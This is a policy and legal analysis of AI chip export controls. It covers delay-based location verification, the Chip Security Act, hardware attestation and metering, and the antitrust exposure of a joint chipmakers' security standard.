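Suppose a server in Singapore checks two chips in the same Malaysian data center. One chip has a slower security processor than the other.

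| | Faster chip | Slower chip |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, both ways | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Signing time | 2 ms | 15 ms |
| Total time | 12 ms | 25 ms |
| Maximum distance if the server ignores signing time | 1,200 km | 2,500 km |
| Maximum distance if the server subtracts signing time | 1,000 km | 1,000 km |

Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. The server can therefore rule out mainland China and Hainan for the faster chip whether or not it subtracts the signing time, but for the slower chip only if it does. It should subtract only time that nobody can shorten, because otherwise the chip could be farther away than the formula allows. Part of the route might be a radio link, where signals travel at about 300 km per ms. At that speed, the limit for the faster chip rises to 1,500 or 1,800 km, which is still short of Hainan.

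Both chips may be much closer than these limits, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that an attacker can only add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip might be. She writes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 and that it can identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes.

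A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in China or the network might just be congested. Someone still has to investigate the chips that reply slowly.

### Inspections, company statements and satellites

Inspectors could visit data centers and count the chips, including any that are switched off, which a server cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that such inspections could begin immediately but require physical access. On-chip reports avoid the visits and may reveal only a general location, but they depend on keeping the chip's private key secret.

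Company attestation is cheaper. A company periodically states that it still has all its chips, and the government relies on the company's honesty and records. In usage attestation, by contrast, the chip signs a report.

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is more precise than measuring delays. But it is easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early technical paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. AI chips also do not normally contain satellite receivers, and satellite signals are weak inside a data center.

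### What the CSET study found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed whether each of these methods was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security.

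The researchers then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is strong evidence that pings are the better value, but it does not mean pings would find most smuggled chips.

CSET described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than IAPS's earlier finding that a software-only system was feasible and relatively cheap. The assessments may differ partly because CSET had a broader program in mind, with inspectors to follow up on failed checks.

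CSET concluded that location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. The leads would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that it has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. More leads would help BIS choose its targets, but it would still need staff to pursue the leads.

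CSET also warned that location verification has significant shortcomings that get too little attention. Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its private key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and its method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A chip cannot respond to a location check while it is in a crate or warehouse, or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet.

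A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but this objection is weaker because an occasional ping requires much less than continuous tracking.

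### What Nvidia's software can do

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is a small share of Nvidia's chips, since the company shipped almost 3 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

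On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips. It had earlier confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

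Nvidia's announcement involved no agreement with a competitor. Its contracts with cloud companies are agreements under section 1 of the Sherman Act, but courts generally judge such terms between a seller and its customers under the rule of reason. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had already recommended that chip designers add software to verify location. However, each maker may build its own system, so a data center with chips from three makers might have to run three different checks.

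### What a common standard would have to settle

A shared system would need rules on at least five subjects:

- Keys: how a chip stores its private key, who issues the key, and what happens if it leaks.
- Servers: who runs them, where they are, and what records they keep.
- Accuracy: how far away a chip may be, how much signing time the server may subtract, and how often it must check.
- Reporting: what counts as a failed check, how long the owner has to explain it, and who informs the government.
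- Certification: who tests chips and servers, and who hears an appeal from a company that fails.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

CSET would first let companies choose their own location verification methods. After a testing period, BIS could require whichever worked best. This would produce evidence before anyone commits to a design, and competitors would not have to agree on anything at first. But the largest chipmaker's system could become the default during the testing period because most data centers would already be using it.

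### How the bill changed

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The stated purpose of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) was to make the Commerce Department "issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, which the bill defined broadly as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism.

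A marked-up July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) added a list of acceptable mechanisms and extended the main deadline. The draft also shows provisions telling Commerce to study ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illicitly acquired chips function. A June 2026 version mentions neither, so the bill now deals mainly with chips' location and hardly with their use.

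The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* and WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, which list official actions on the bill, both list a 42–0 recorded vote. Their account is better evidence because it includes a count. The committee may also have held a voice vote on the amended text before the recorded vote to send the bill to the full House.

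In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based verification through a trusted server
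- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Rehman (2026) compares the committee's version with the original bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The table adds Huizenga's June amendment. All periods run from the date the Act becomes law unless otherwise noted.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
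| Exported chips need a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports of suspected diversion or failed checks | Required | Required | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, within 2 years of the study | Required if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Under the June version, Commerce would report its plans to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. Stronger mechanisms might take four years. A year seems realistic for the basic requirement, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that would take about that long to put in place.

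Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections may be predictable, which would let a company move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Commerce could still require surprise visits in its rule.

The June version does not apply to chips inside the United States or to companies that only manufacture chips for others. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. Commerce could not treat the Act as an instruction to require physical changes to hardware, or features that might hinder a chip, such as a kill switch.

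The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the legislation explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the bill's text only prevents anyone from reading it as an instruction to require such features, and does not stop a chipmaker from adding them.

### Does the industry think it can be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

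Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in saying it is practical. But his account fits Nvidia's decision, less than three weeks later, to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some customers. The SIA's statement could still be partly true, because the SIA speaks for many companies and some may not have Nvidia's security hardware or software. A system that works in ordinary data centers might also fail against a determined smuggler.

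Petitioning immunity generally covers joint lobbying against a bill, even if the claims are exaggerated, but it would not cover an agreement like the one SawStop alleged. Nothing in Foster's account suggests that chipmakers agreed to withhold location checks, and Nvidia's announcement in November suggests that they did not.

### The annual defense bill

Supporters hope to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Huizenga drafted an amendment to do this in August 2025 (Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the Act did not become law that year.

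The second attempt went further. A July 2026 news report, reposted as Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), said that the Act and two other chip bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill. It also noted significant opposition from the tech industry. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill by mid-October. On November 18, Rehman wrote that negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing and that the final text was due in December, so the Act was still a proposal at the start of that month.

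### Commerce would write the rule

Under the June version, Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require after consulting chip companies, security experts and academics. The amendment gives no role to a standards body. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an earlier Commerce export rule that required certain foreign buyers to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the intended country. The rule named delay-based verification as one option.

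But the bill leaves many details open. It refers to a "trusted landmark server" without specifying how accurate the server must be or what messages it should exchange with the chip. Commerce could write those specifications itself, let each company choose its own, or adopt a private standard, as Circular A-119 generally encourages.

This choice affects the antitrust risk. Chipmakers that only send joint comments to Commerce are petitioning the government, but if they vote on the specifications, they could face a claim like the one in *Allied Tube*. Whether the 2004 Act would limit their damages is a separate question.

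### How a standard could favor one maker

A reasonable-sounding rule can exclude a competitor. In the Singapore example, a standard that required a reply within 20 ms would reject the slower chip and accept the faster one beside it. A performance standard would require only proof that the chip was outside China. The slower chip could then pass if it used a nearer server or if an independent laboratory confirmed its signing time.

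The same problem could arise with key storage. Commerce could not use the Act to force a maker to change its hardware, so a chip without secure key storage might need inspections instead of inexpensive pings. That is fair if the chip is less secure, but harder to defend if the standard prescribes one maker's security module when another design protects the key equally well.

Even the choice of mechanisms the bill allows helps some companies more than others. Company attestation suits Google and Amazon, which run many of their own chips in their own data centers and can keep continuous control of them. A start-up that sells chips to foreign data centers would often lack that control, so it would probably depend on pings or inspections.

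Companies that sell verification services also have something to gain. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply, a location verification company, urged Congress to pass the bill. Such lobbying is lawful, but if a company like GeoComply voted on a standard that required its own technology, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as the steel companies in *Allied Tube*.

Control of the servers may matter most, because if Nvidia's servers became the industry standard, AMD would need a competitor's cooperation to prove where its own chips were. Nvidia could charge high fees or respond slowly to technical problems, and it might learn a lot about AMD's customers. CSET recommends an independent operator, which would remove most of this risk as long as no chipmaker controlled it.

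### Location data and divided markets

Agreements between competitors to divide markets by territory are illegal per se, but they are also hard to keep. Each company is tempted to sell in the other's territory, and resellers move products across borders. Shared location records could solve this problem for a cartel. If one chipmaker secretly agreed to stay out of the Gulf and another to stay out of Southeast Asia, each could soon see whether the other's chips were turning up in its territory.

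A single chipmaker could also use location checks to maintain different prices in different countries. It might sell a chip more cheaply in India than in Germany and refuse software support to any chip moved to another country. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can already restrict where a chip is used. A chipmaker acting alone would face less antitrust risk than a cartel, but a dominant company such as Nvidia would still have to consider section 2 of the Sherman Act.

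The government's rule could make a private agreement between chipmakers to divide territories harder to detect. Under the June version, Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. Chipmakers would then have a legitimate reason to treat regions differently, and a court might have trouble telling whether they were responding to the rule or carrying out such an agreement.

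The safest design would give competitors no location data. The server needs to report only whether a chip has passed its check, and Dorsey notes that the delay-based method can confirm a location without sending any other data about the chip's user. But the bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. That record would help catch smugglers, but it would also be valuable to any chipmaker that saw a competitor's entries.

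## Usage attestation, from personal computers to AI chips

Usage attestation is meant to show what a chip is doing, whereas a location check shows only where it is. Computer makers began writing a shared standard for a simple form of attestation in 1999. It became an international standard despite fierce criticism that it would help large companies lock out rivals.

### The Trusted Platform Module

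Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance in 1999 to make personal computers more secure. It specified the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that protects secret keys and can report what software a computer has loaded.

According to Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, these companies worked together because IBM already sold computers with its own security chip, other companies were considering similar ones, and the industry needed a single standard. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, thought the hostile public reaction to the serial number in Intel's Pentium 3 processors had led Intel to form a consortium and "seek safety in numbers". Both accounts may be right. AI chipmakers could also want a joint standard so that no single company takes the blame for a feature that customers dislike.

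The alliance's steering committee could act only by unanimous vote. In 2003 a nonprofit corporation, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the work with an easier voting rule, as Tech Monitor reported. Members had to license relevant patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the group kept its draft work confidential, and companies could join the top tier only by invitation. The first top-tier members were AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Slides from the Trusted Computing Group (2003) show that these five sat on the board, that a second tier of members, including Nvidia, elected additional directors, and that board decisions needed a two-thirds majority. A briefing by the Trusted Computing Group (2004) lists nine directors, so the five founders needed only one more vote to pass a decision.

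The International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published version 1.2 of the specification in 2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group (2009). For version 2.0, the Trusted Computing Group submitted its finished text to a vote of national standards bodies. Its *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted yes, including the United States, China and Russia. A much broader group therefore formally approved the specification than the one that designed it.

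### How attestation works

Attestation has three steps: measurement, signing and checking.

Measurement begins when the computer starts. A small piece of fixed code runs first. Before it hands over to the next program, it computes that program's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and sends it to the TPM. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The TPM combines each measurement with the value already in its register:

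new value = hash(old value, measurement)

No program can write a value of its choice directly into the register. An altered program could send extra measurements and change the result, but it could not produce the value that the original software would have.

Next, an outsider who wants a report sends a random number, as in a location check. The TPM signs this number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip. A separate permanent key lets a third party confirm that the signature came from a genuine TPM. An owner can create many signing keys, which makes it harder for two websites to tell that they are dealing with the same computer.

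Finally, the outsider checks the signature and compares the value with a list of values for known software. Whoever writes the list, not the chip, decides whether the software is good or bad, and so has a lot of power.

### Lockout and the owner's control

Critics mainly objected that outsiders could use these reports to set conditions. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schoen (2003) recalled in *Trusted Computing* that Microsoft's MSN website had briefly refused to serve other companies' browsers. Users got around the block by making their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's, which attestation would have made impossible.

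Anderson gave the example of a law firm that wants to stop using Microsoft Office. In 2003 it only had to install new software, train its staff and convert its files. Once it held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would need each client's permission to move the files. The firm would probably keep using Office, and Microsoft could raise its prices.

Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, replied that the critics had confused the TPM with Microsoft's separate plans for Windows. The TPM only responds to requests. It cannot stop a program from running, it contains no list of approved software, and the owner can switch it off. The Trusted Computing Group also promised that owners would have to opt in, and said it did not certify software or keep databases.

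Schoen did not think owners had a real choice about sending a report, because a bank could refuse to serve anyone who declined. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner who was physically at the computer send a report that did not match its actual software. Outsiders could still detect changes made by a virus, but not changes the owner had chosen to make. Schoen accepted that this would rule out some uses, such as sending data to a computer whose owner the sender did not trust.

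Those are the uses that matter for AI governance. An auditor or export official wants to check the owner, so an Owner Override would make the report worthless. Physical tampering is also a bigger problem for AI chips. Safford explained that the TPM's designers had not tried to protect it against an owner with physical access to the chip, but a governance feature on an AI chip would need that protection.

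The group later published principles for using its technology. In a 2005 commentary, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society welcomed them but pointed out that the group had no way to punish violations. Under the principles, coercion was an inappropriate use of the technology, but preventing anticompetitive behavior was outside the group's scope. The Center also warned that a company could easily hide an anticompetitive motive behind the word "security", which the principles did not define. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had similarly objected to a draft that warned against "artificial" barriers to interoperability, and the Center agreed that there was no consensus on what made a barrier artificial.

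Anderson expected US antitrust agencies to tolerate the group, since they had not seemed worried about consortia whose standards were open to all companies. He thought European law might be stricter, partly because high membership fees made it hard for small businesses to join.

He also warned that by 2008 the drawbacks of turning the technology off might be intolerable. That was too pessimistic, at least about the date. PCs commonly use the TPM to protect disk encryption keys and to check that the computer starts with trusted software. But the promise that owners could opt in has weakened, because Microsoft made a TPM a requirement for Windows 11. Once the chip was common enough, Microsoft could impose this requirement without the group's agreement.

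### A security supplier that lost the contract

The Trusted Computing Group did not choose a supplier for TPMs, and by 2003 Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor all sold them. Competitors that jointly pick one supplier's security product face a different antitrust risk, which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered in a case about Unix, an operating system for larger computers.

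According to *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* (Boudin, 1998), Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and other computer makers formed the Open Software Foundation in 1988. They said they feared that AT&T, which had invented Unix, wanted to make its own version dominant. The foundation began developing a competing version and asked Addamax and SecureWare to bid for its security component. It chose SecureWare in December 1989. One witness agreed that Addamax's product was like a Cadillac and SecureWare's like a Chevette, but Addamax's price may also have been higher. Addamax began phasing out the product by 1991 and sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital, alleging price fixing and a boycott.

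The First Circuit refused to apply the per se rule. A joint venture that makes a new product can benefit the economy, and deciding which components to buy, from whom and at what price is part of making it. Unless the venture is a sham, courts judge those decisions under the rule of reason. Boudin added that joint ventures are not automatically legal. Addamax's most straightforward claim was that the members together bought enough security software to force its price below the competitive level.

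No court decided whether that was true, because the parties agreed to try the question of harm first. The trial judge assumed that the defendants had broken the law and heard 12 days of evidence on whether this had hurt Addamax. He found that the assumed violation had not been a material cause of the company's losses. Addamax had entered a risky market late, with an expensive product that lacked an important government certification, and it had begun losing customers before the foundation made its choice. The First Circuit upheld the ruling in 1998, more than seven years after Addamax sued.

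Chipmakers that chose one company's security module for a shared standard could rely on this case, but their position would be weaker. The foundation was building a product, not just writing a specification. Its members also remained free to buy Addamax's software for their own systems, while a standard that required one particular module would keep chipmakers from using a competing one. The foundation had registered under the 1984 law that Congress later extended to standards bodies, but Boudin wrote that this did not directly matter to the issues on appeal.

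### What AI chips can attest today

Nvidia's data center chips already produce signed reports. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the company's technology, the chip signs with a key derived from identities embedded in the silicon. The reports' main commercial purpose is confidential computing, which lets customers use a cloud company's chips without letting the company read their data.

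*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The customer's software runs in an isolated, encrypted environment. A remote checker receives one report on that environment from the computer's main processor and another from the AI chip. The AI chip releases the session keys only after both reports pass. On a system with several AI chips, the hardware also encrypts the links between them. In April 2026, Ansari described the lack of multi-chip support as the central limitation, so the technology has advanced quickly. But a large training run can use thousands of chips, and an auditor would still need a way to combine their reports.

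These reports show which software the system loaded at launch, but not how many operations it then performed, what data it used or what model it produced. The table gives the readiness of methods that would show more, based mainly on Ansari's ratings.

| What an outsider could check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and started with known software | Signed report | In commercial use |
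| The job had certain properties, such as a completed safety test | Isolated environment and signed record | Needs research to resist determined cheating |
| How many operations the chip performed | On-chip metering | Needs research |
| How a developer trained a model | Saved snapshots and partial reruns | Needs research |

One reason for caution is that researchers repeatedly broke SGX, Intel's earlier isolation technology, as Ansari notes. Another is that some chips have their cryptography built into the hardware, so owners may have to replace the chips if a method becomes unsafe. A standard that required all makers to use the same signature method could therefore leave them all exposed at once.

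### Counting operations

Ansari compares three metering designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already on Nvidia's H100, which track operations, memory use and network traffic. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a dishonest owner.

Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each one deducts from a usage allowance and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total.

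The remaining design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where companies are cooperative, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

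A shared standard would also have to define what counts as one operation. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more work than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the standard might count it as two operations instead of one. A chip that did a job in 16-bit arithmetic would then report twice as many operations as a competitor's chip that did the same job in 8-bit arithmetic, and customers using the 16-bit chip would reach a legal limit sooner. If the standard counted each multiplication as one operation, the two chips would report the same total.

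*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends data sources that are consistent across chip types, because they need less adjustment for each one. An existing prototype measures electric power in fine detail. Power readings would probably not favor any chipmaker's internal design, but they also reveal less. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

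### Checking a training run

To prove how it trained a model, a developer could save snapshots of the model during training and record which data it used between them. An auditor would rerun a few segments of the training and check that each one led to the next snapshot. But the auditor needs the model and its data to do this, and Scher and Thiergart consider it "a tall order" to build computers that both sides trust with this material.

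They also describe compute accounting, in which a data center records what its chips did to show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours. If each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the other 200,000 chip-hours allow about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 7% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The method works only if the inspectors know about every chip and every month, because a developer could spread a forbidden run over several chips or several months.

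Some of this checking could be done outside the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. Data centers could add some of these devices to chips they already own. An independent company might be able to make them, which would leave chipmakers with much less to agree on. Baker and colleagues expect that both on-chip and off-chip checks will be possible to evade until research makes substantial progress.

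### Existing specifications

Chipmakers would not have to start from nothing. Several open specifications already cover parts of hardware attestation:

- The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines messages that let one component identify and check another. DMTF, an industry standards association, writes it, and Nvidia's chips use it to set up confidential computing.
- The Trusted Computing Group maintains the TPM specification, a method called DICE for giving small devices a unique identity, and the Reference Integrity Manifest, a signed list of the measurements a checker should expect.
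- OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the security processor itself. The nonprofit lowRISC leads OpenTitan. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra.

Three of the four largest US makers of AI chips have worked together on a security design. A governance standard could reuse this design for identity and signatures, and add only a few new fields, such as an operation count. The makers would then have less to negotiate, and so fewer chances to disadvantage a competitor.

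Open designs also partly address another of Schoen's concerns, that a manufacturer could secretly build the hardware incorrectly or hide private information in its reports. Outsiders can inspect a published design, but they also need to verify that the finished chip matches it, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Format, shipping and refusal

Chipmakers could make three quite different agreements and call each of them an attestation standard.

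| What the makers agree | What buyers can still choose | Main competition question |
|---|---|---|
| A common report format | Any chip, with or without the feature | Does the format favor one maker's design? |
| To ship the feature on every chip | Any maker, but no chip without the feature | Have competitors removed an option that some buyers want? |
| To limit chips that fail the check | Only chips that pass | Have competitors jointly refused to deal with a rival or its customers? |

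A common format for usage reports resembles the shared connector between chips and servers. It can help a small chipmaker, because auditors' existing software could read the chipmaker's reports. Most of the risk lies in details such as how to count operations. The Trusted Computing Group largely limited itself to this kind of standard. It specified a chip but let manufacturers decide whether to install it and owners decide whether to use it.

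If makers agree to ship the feature, none of them loses customers by going first. But they also end competition over whether to include it, as the mobile operators did with the eSIM lock. Under a milder agreement, makers would ship the feature switched off and let the owner turn it on. An AI developer could then use it to prove that it obeyed the law, but an inspector could not rely on it to catch violations, because a developer breaking the law could leave it off.

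An agreement to limit chips that fail attestation is the most dangerous kind, partly because a chip can fail for innocent reasons. Every firmware update changes the hash, so an updated chip fails until someone adds the new value to the list. If Nvidia controlled the list and took three weeks to add an update from AMD, AMD's customers would have to choose between running old firmware and losing service. Some proposals would go further than denying updates or support. Ansari describes one in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its license expires. If chip makers issued those licenses jointly, they could switch off products a competitor had already sold. This would closely resemble the gas utilities' boycott alleged in *Radiant Burners*.

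### What rivals could learn from usage reports

Usage reports can reveal more about a business than location records do. They may show how many chips a customer has, how busy they are and when a large job begins. If AMD could see that a cloud company's Nvidia chips were idle most of the time, it would know the company was unlikely to order more soon.

It would be worse if every maker could see every other maker's reports. A company that secretly cut its price to win a large customer could expect its competitors to notice within weeks and match the offer, so it would have less reason to cut the price. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes, who held about 90% of a regional market, had told one another the latest prices they had charged specific customers. The Court held that the exchange was illegal even though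 the makers had not agreed to charge any particular price.

Google and Amazon raise an additional concern because they make chips, rent out computing power and develop their own AI models. Reports from a competing developer's chips could show them the size and timing of that developer's next training run. This could harm competition between AI models even if it had no effect on the market for chips.

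A report can limit these risks by containing less information. For example, it could state only whether a training run had passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Baker and colleagues recommend techniques that keep the underlying data confidential, and they would apply the checks only to companies that use thousands of chips for several months. If auditors had to use a chipmaker's online service to check reports, the chipmaker would learn which customers they were examining and when. Publishing the certificates and expected values would let auditors do the checks themselves.

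The TPM's method of protecting privacy would be harder to copy. Changing the signing key hides which computer sent a report, but compute accounting depends on knowing which chips have reported. Otherwise an owner could submit one chip's idle hours several times to hide what the others were doing. Someone therefore has to keep records that identify each chip, and the record keeper should not be a company that competes with the chip's maker or owner.

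## Applying the 2004 Act to a chipmakers' standard

Suppose four large chipmakers set up a nonprofit, the Council, to write a standard for location verification and usage attestation. Under the standard, a chip must answer a trusted server within a fixed time and send a signed report on its software. The Council tests chips and certifies the ones that pass. The four companies promise each other to ship only certified chips. Two of them also run large cloud services and promise to install only certified chips in those services.

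A start-up makes a chip whose slower security processor responds too late, so the Council refuses to certify it. The start-up sues and proves that it lost $100 million. Of this, $40 million would have come from independent cloud companies, which decided for themselves to buy certified chips. The other $60 million would have come from the two chipmakers' cloud services.

Courts have said very little about the 2004 Act, so most answers about this case have to be inferred from its text.

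### Would the Council qualify?

The Council as described would almost certainly not qualify. Congress wanted standards bodies to balance interests so that no one group dominates, but four companies in the same business hold all the Council's votes. Meeting without a formal organization would not help the makers either. The Act does not count participants as part of a standards body, so without a separate organization there would be nobody for it to protect.

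The Council could add seats. Under the American National Standards Institute's historical limit for safety standards, four chipmakers would need a committee of at least 12, with perhaps four seats for buyers and four for independent experts. But two of the chipmakers also buy chips for their clouds, and if their cloud divisions took two of the buyers' seats, the four companies would hold six of the 12 votes even though the categories still looked balanced. To prevent this, the Council would have to count each company once, whichever division sent the engineer.

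Under the findings in the U.S. Code, openness would require letting the start-up attend, have its position considered, and appeal an adverse decision. The start-up could have used these rights to argue that the server should subtract signing time. The Council would have to consider the argument but could still reject it.

The chipmakers could instead write a draft themselves and submit it to an established standards body, much as the Trusted Computing Group did with its TPM specification. The Act's protection would probably cover that body's review and approval but not the chipmakers' earlier drafting, because the Act applies only to actions that a standards body takes.

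### Which acts count as standards work

Even if the Council changes its membership to qualify, the Act protects it only for "standards development activity". The table applies that term's definition in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* to the example.

| Act | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and revising the specification | Yes | This is the core of the definition |
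| Ruling on whether a slow reply meets the standard | Yes | The definition includes interpretation |
| Testing and certifying chips | Yes | The definition includes conformity assessment |
| Comparing the costs of two security designs | Partly | Only if the work reasonably requires it |
| Promising to ship or install only certified chips | Probably not | It concerns what members sell and buy |
| Giving each maker its own sales territory | No | The Act excludes market allocation |

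The Council could make a decent argument that the Act covers the promise. In the same law, Congress expressly excluded agreements about members' own production and distribution from the definition of a joint venture. It left that exclusion off the list of exclusions for standards bodies, so a court might infer that Congress meant to protect such agreements when standards bodies make them.

More likely, Congress saw no need for the exclusion. A joint venture can make products, so Congress had to separate the venture's business from its members' own. Standards work means writing, interpreting and applying a standard, none of which includes deciding what members will sell. The Act also covers only what the standards body does, and the four makers made their promise to each other. The Council could address that second problem by making the promise a membership rule. But PTCRB, the phone-testing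 organization, dropped a similar rule after the Justice Department objected.

Territorial limits are harder to classify, because every location standard needs a list of places where chips are allowed. If the list copies US export rules, the chipmakers have not divided any market, since the same limits apply to all of them. If the chipmakers divide countries among themselves, the Act does not protect them, even if the division makes smuggling easier to detect.

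Suppose the four makers add three countries to the list because smugglers often use them, although exports there are legal. This may not be market allocation, because none of the makers gets those countries for itself. But it is a joint refusal to sell there, and it would probably fall outside the Act for the same reasons as the promise.

### Who would pay

The start-up's loss does not prove that anyone broke the law. Under the rule of reason, the start-up would have to show harm to competition, and a time limit with a sound technical basis might well be lawful. The table shows the most that each side could owe, before interest and legal fees, if the court found both the standard and the promise unlawful.

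| | The Council | The four makers, jointly |
|---|---|---|
| The Council joined in the promise and does not qualify or did not notify | $300 million | $300 million |
| The Council joined in the promise, but it qualifies and notified | $220 million | $300 million |
| The Council qualifies, notified and stayed out of the promise | $40 million | $300 million |

The $220 million is single damages on the $40 million lost because of the standard plus treble damages on the $60 million lost because of the promise. The start-up could collect $300 million from all the defendants combined.

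The Council therefore has a strong reason to stay out of any agreement on what its members ship or buy. The start-up would want to blame the promise for as much of its loss as possible, because it could recover three times as much from the Council for each dollar lost to the promise as for each dollar lost to the standard. The parties in *Allied Tube* disagreed about whether a jury could separate two causes of the same lost sales, and the same dispute seems likely here.

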